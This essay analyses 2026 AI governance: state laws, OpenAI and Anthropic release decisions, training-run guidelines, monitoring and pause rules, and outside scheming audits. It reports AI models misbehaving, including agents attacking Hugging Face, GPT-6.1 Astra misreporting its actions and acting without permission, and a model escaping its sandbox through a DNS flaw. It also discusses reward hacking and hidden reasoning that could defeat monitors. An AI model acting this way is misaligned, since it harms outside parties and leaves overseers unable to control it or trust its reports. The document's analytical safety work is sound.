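California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and the law uses the same threshold as OpenAI's second framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold defines which events a developer must address but, unlike HSE's figures for British industry, doesn't limit how probable they may be. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

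New York came closer to setting a criterion. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have been a legal limit, though someone would have had to judge which risks were unreasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's approach, and it takes effect in January 2027. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds, but neither state has set one.

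Penalties for breaking one's own rules also give developers a reason to write rules that are hard to break, either by using vague terms or by keeping stricter commitments in a separate document. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one that California's law requires, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level appears in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Keeping the documents separate may encourage companies to promise more than the law demands, but it could also mean that the state can't fine OpenAI for breaking the stricter promise. Calvin makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which he says was the first to write a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance.

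Older laws may still apply. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on the claims. In nuisance cases, California courts ask whether an interference with the public was substantial and unreasonable, which involves comparing the harm with the social value of the conduct. If the case goes that far, a judge may have to weigh the risks OpenAI accepted, much as Lord Justice Asquith weighed the mine owner's in 1949, and would have no published limit to start from.

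## AI release and training decisions of 2026 compared with their stated criteria

OpenAI also had no published limit on the probability of harm when it made two release decisions in September 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions early in the month and later canceled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month.

A reader can write out each decision as an argument, as the board did in the invented release, and check how far the published premises support it. The premises entail the decision if accepting all of them and rejecting the decision would be inconsistent. They only permit it if they remove a stated bar to it but are also consistent with other choices. Otherwise, they leave the decision open.

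### Releasing GPT-6 Astra with restrictions

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems, without a person directing each step. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the evidence came from public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, and Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark.

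The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in Daybreak, an OpenAI access programme, came first and that paying users and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists further precautions, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model.

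The argument for the release can take this form:

- **Capability finding:** Astra has reached the Critical level.
- **Criterion:** OpenAI does not deploy a model at this level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
- **Safeguards finding:** these restrictions sufficiently minimise that risk.
- **Decision rule:** OpenAI may release a model that meets the criterion if its leadership approves.
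- **Conclusion:** with its leadership's approval, OpenAI may release Astra under these restrictions.

The capability finding and the criterion entail that Astra needed safeguards before release, but they don't determine which safeguards were enough. No test result alone could show that the safeguards were enough, because the framework has no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.

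OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those on its public products in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It had since added stronger ones. But because engineers already understood that attack, the test is weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop an unfamiliar one, which matters a great deal for a model that can find unknown flaws.

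The safeguards finding, if accepted, permits release but doesn't require it. OpenAI could have accepted every premise and still kept Astra inside the Daybreak programme, or withheld it. In August OpenAI had stated the principle that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. That supports giving defenders early access, but it doesn't determine how long a head start they need or who counts as a defender. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. Another company with the same principle and test results could have set different limits.

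### Releasing Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's August Risk Report concluded that severe and pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. To get from there to the release of Opus 5.5 in September, a reader needs several more premises:

- **Transfer premise:** the August conclusion also holds for Opus 5.5 as released.
- **Weapons premise:** with its safeguards, Opus 5.5 adds no more than an acceptable amount to the risk from biological and chemical weapons.
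- **Decision rule:** Anthropic may release a model if undetected misalignment is very unlikely and the added weapons risk is acceptable.

The August conclusion therefore does not settle whether to release the model. The transfer premise needs evidence about the new model, because further training can make a model's behaviour worse, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision rule also needs a defence. Suppose undetected misalignment of this kind would create a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe within a year. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the yearly risk from misalignment is 1 in 10,000. If it means 1 in 10,000, the risk is 1 in a million. Both figures are above the ceiling in the invented release, and they differ by a factor of 100 even though both are consistent with "very unlikely".

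The blogger thezvi proposed a more exact rule. Because Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic clearly ahead, thezvi argued, the company should release no new model at the Opus level or above until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or somebody else plausibly caught up. Anthropic could apply most of this rule without estimating any risk. But the rule is about when Anthropic can wait without losing its lead, and a competitor catching up is not evidence that Anthropic's next model is safe.

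### Calling off GPT-6.1 Astra

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal in an interview that thezvi quotes. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, since it didn't always tell users honestly which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

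According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the decision not to ship the model was "normal course" and that the model would not have been good for users. On 18 November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

These accounts are compatible, since an assistant that misreports its own actions is both unsafe and a poor product. They do suggest different decision rules, however:

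- **Safety rule:** OpenAI does not release a model until it meets the company's safety standards.
- **Product rule:** OpenAI does not release a model that would be bad for users.

The safety rule would hold back a later model that failed the same tests, even if users liked it and found it useful, while the product rule might allow its release. Both rules lead to the same decision on the actual model, so Hitchcock's requirement that a rule must hold for hypothetical cases helps distinguish them. Altman may have meant that holding back a model on safety grounds is now part of normal business, in which case he and Jain were describing the same rule. His remark, as thezvi reports it, doesn't make clear whether he meant this.

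Under the safety rule, if GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the standards, OpenAI could not release it yet. The published premises therefore entail the decision not to release it, but they did not entail either of the releases. The difference has little to do with the quality of the evidence, since a single failed condition rules out a release, while meeting a condition is not enough to justify one.

The test results alone do not show that GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard, because Jain compared it with its predecessor, and a model can do worse than its predecessor and still meet such a standard. The comparison would be enough under a rule that no new model may be less aligned than the last. The French railway criterion is a similar rule for signalling, but it concerns overall safety, so an AI version might let better behaviour elsewhere make up for more deception. In *The AI policy window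 is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) mentions an alignment test that Astra had to pass before wider use inside OpenAI, but does not give the result it needed. Readers therefore have to take the company's word that Astra failed.

OpenAI's decision was also limited to one version of the model. The company hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later members of the GPT-6 family.

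### Safety documents for training runs

A model can cause harm before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so no release decision could have prevented the attack. On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to start or continue a frontier training run. The Indian Express points out that they apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment.

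The documents have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes finding and repairing training tasks that a model could exploit to earn rewards without doing the work. Developers should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. Containment covers the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which the model runs. For monitoring, records of what agents do should be tamper-proof so that investigators can rely on them. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, adds that developers should be able to trace where they used a misaligned model's output, for instance to grade another model, so that they can remove its effects.

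*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the approval process. Once the documents are complete, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, must be able to see the documents, and auditors must have enough access to check them.

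A veto makes wrongful approval less likely but causes more delay. Suppose each of three leaders independently has an 80% chance of judging a run correctly, like the reviewers on the invented panel. With vetoes, an unsafe run goes ahead only if all three are wrong, so 0.8% of unsafe runs would go ahead, compared with 10.4% under majority voting. But the leaders would also block 48.8% of safe runs, compared with 10.4% under majority voting. The real gain in safety is probably smaller, because the leaders read the same documents and may make the same mistakes. The dissent could help with this if its writer actually looks for different evidence.

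None of this specifies how much risk justifies a veto by the leaders. Some of the other guidelines lead to a decision without further judgement. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the developer must activate a plan to pause every related run. A serious defeater, to use Bloomfield and Rushby's term, therefore has an immediate consequence, and nobody has to decide first whether the run is still safe enough.

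After a severe incident, researchers should investigate the cause, and the company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings. thezvi would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it or the model abandons it.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. This is a reasonable worry about evidence, since tests on one model may reveal little about how a more capable one will behave. It is a weaker reason for not stating an acceptable level of risk. A developer could state what chance of an escape it would tolerate and admit that it can't yet show that a run stays below that level.

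Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objects to what he reads as OpenAI's starting point, that reinforcement learning must happen and the company will try to minimise incidents. He thinks training should happen only if the developer can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it is well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay, but treats potentially unlimited damage differently. Given the same risk estimate, Heelan, thezvi and OpenAI might still disagree about whether the training run should continue.

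### Reviews at each stage

By November, OpenAI had extended its reviews beyond training. It divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different protections as the model gains wider access to the world.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments with no live internet | Sandboxes and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' practical work, including company systems | Alignment, system-level controls and monitoring |
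| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment and system-level controls |

Evidence that a sandbox contains a model can support further research, but it is of little use in the safety review before internal deployment, because deployment takes the model out of the sandbox. Reviewers then need evidence that the model behaves well when it could misbehave. They may refer their decision to the Safety Advisory Group, and the board committee may oversee it.

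On 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the settings of the domain name system, which translates web addresses, to get around its isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described new controls designed so that no single compromise of a workload or supporting service would give access to the internet. The incident is at least a warning against treating what controls are designed to do as evidence that they do it.

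The same August document contains one of OpenAI's clearest decision rules. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as the law did on the mine owner in *Edwards*. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass before the teams pause anything. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this shortens only the time needed to carry out a pause once someone has ordered it.

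OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring also added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. A regulator applying ALARP would ask whether the next improvement in monitoring was worth its cost, but OpenAI doesn't need to make that comparison to decide whether its protections are sufficient.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and staff, according to what each assessment needs. One of the organisations, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the four claims it will test:

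1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Doubt about the fourth claim weakens the evidence for the second and third, because if a model could hide its reasoning, assessors might see no attempts even though it had made some. Apollo plans to have six people inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full-time, that is 24 person-months, six times as much as the external review of DeepMind's scheming case took.

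Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases and can show whether a premise is well supported, but OpenAI's leaders will still decide what to do with a model if one of the four claims fails.

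### The proposals of 30 November

Each company had been setting its own standards. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The Turkish news outlet A News reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each threshold before building more powerful systems. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

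The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations to decide when a model has reached it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the one after that 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4, and its perplexity on those two words is the inverse, 4.

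Perplexity is attractive as a trigger because developers can calculate it exactly, provided they use the same test text and correct for differences in how models divide text into pieces. But it measures prediction, and two models with the same perplexity may differ in how easy they are to monitor. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at carrying out tasks without improving its text prediction, so the other evaluations would have to detect that progress.

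OpenAI's proposal has the form of a decision rule under which a developer may go beyond a threshold only if it has shown that its safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the exact threshold and the way to pass the check remain open. Until somebody specifies both, two developers could accept the rule and still disagree about whether either has to stop.

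Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. This value principle ranks two outcomes but doesn't settle what a developer should do when the outcome is uncertain. If any chance of losing control is too much, the principle probably forbids superintelligence altogether, because no safeguard is certain to work. If some chance is acceptable, somebody has to say how large it may be and who may accept it on everyone else's behalf.

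OpenAI argued that common standards would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to competitors, and cited what it lost by pausing in September. This is a good reason to have a shared rule, but it doesn't show where the thresholds should be. A standards body could address that question. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning in September to set one up by early 2027.

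On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a different proposal, that the government should have the power to block unacceptable risk through a defined process. Such a power could settle a case without agreement on a number. If the law forbids developers from releasing a model the government has blocked, and the government has blocked this one, it follows that its developer may not release it. A defined process can also specify who decides, what evidence they see and how a company can appeal.

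A power to block releases doesn't by itself define "unacceptable", so officials would have to apply a limit set elsewhere or weigh each case. A release might also go ahead while they were still reading the evidence, unless the process required the developer to wait. Under a licensing system like the one for British reactors, the developer can't start until the regulator agrees, so officials who were unsure about a model would stop it by not deciding.
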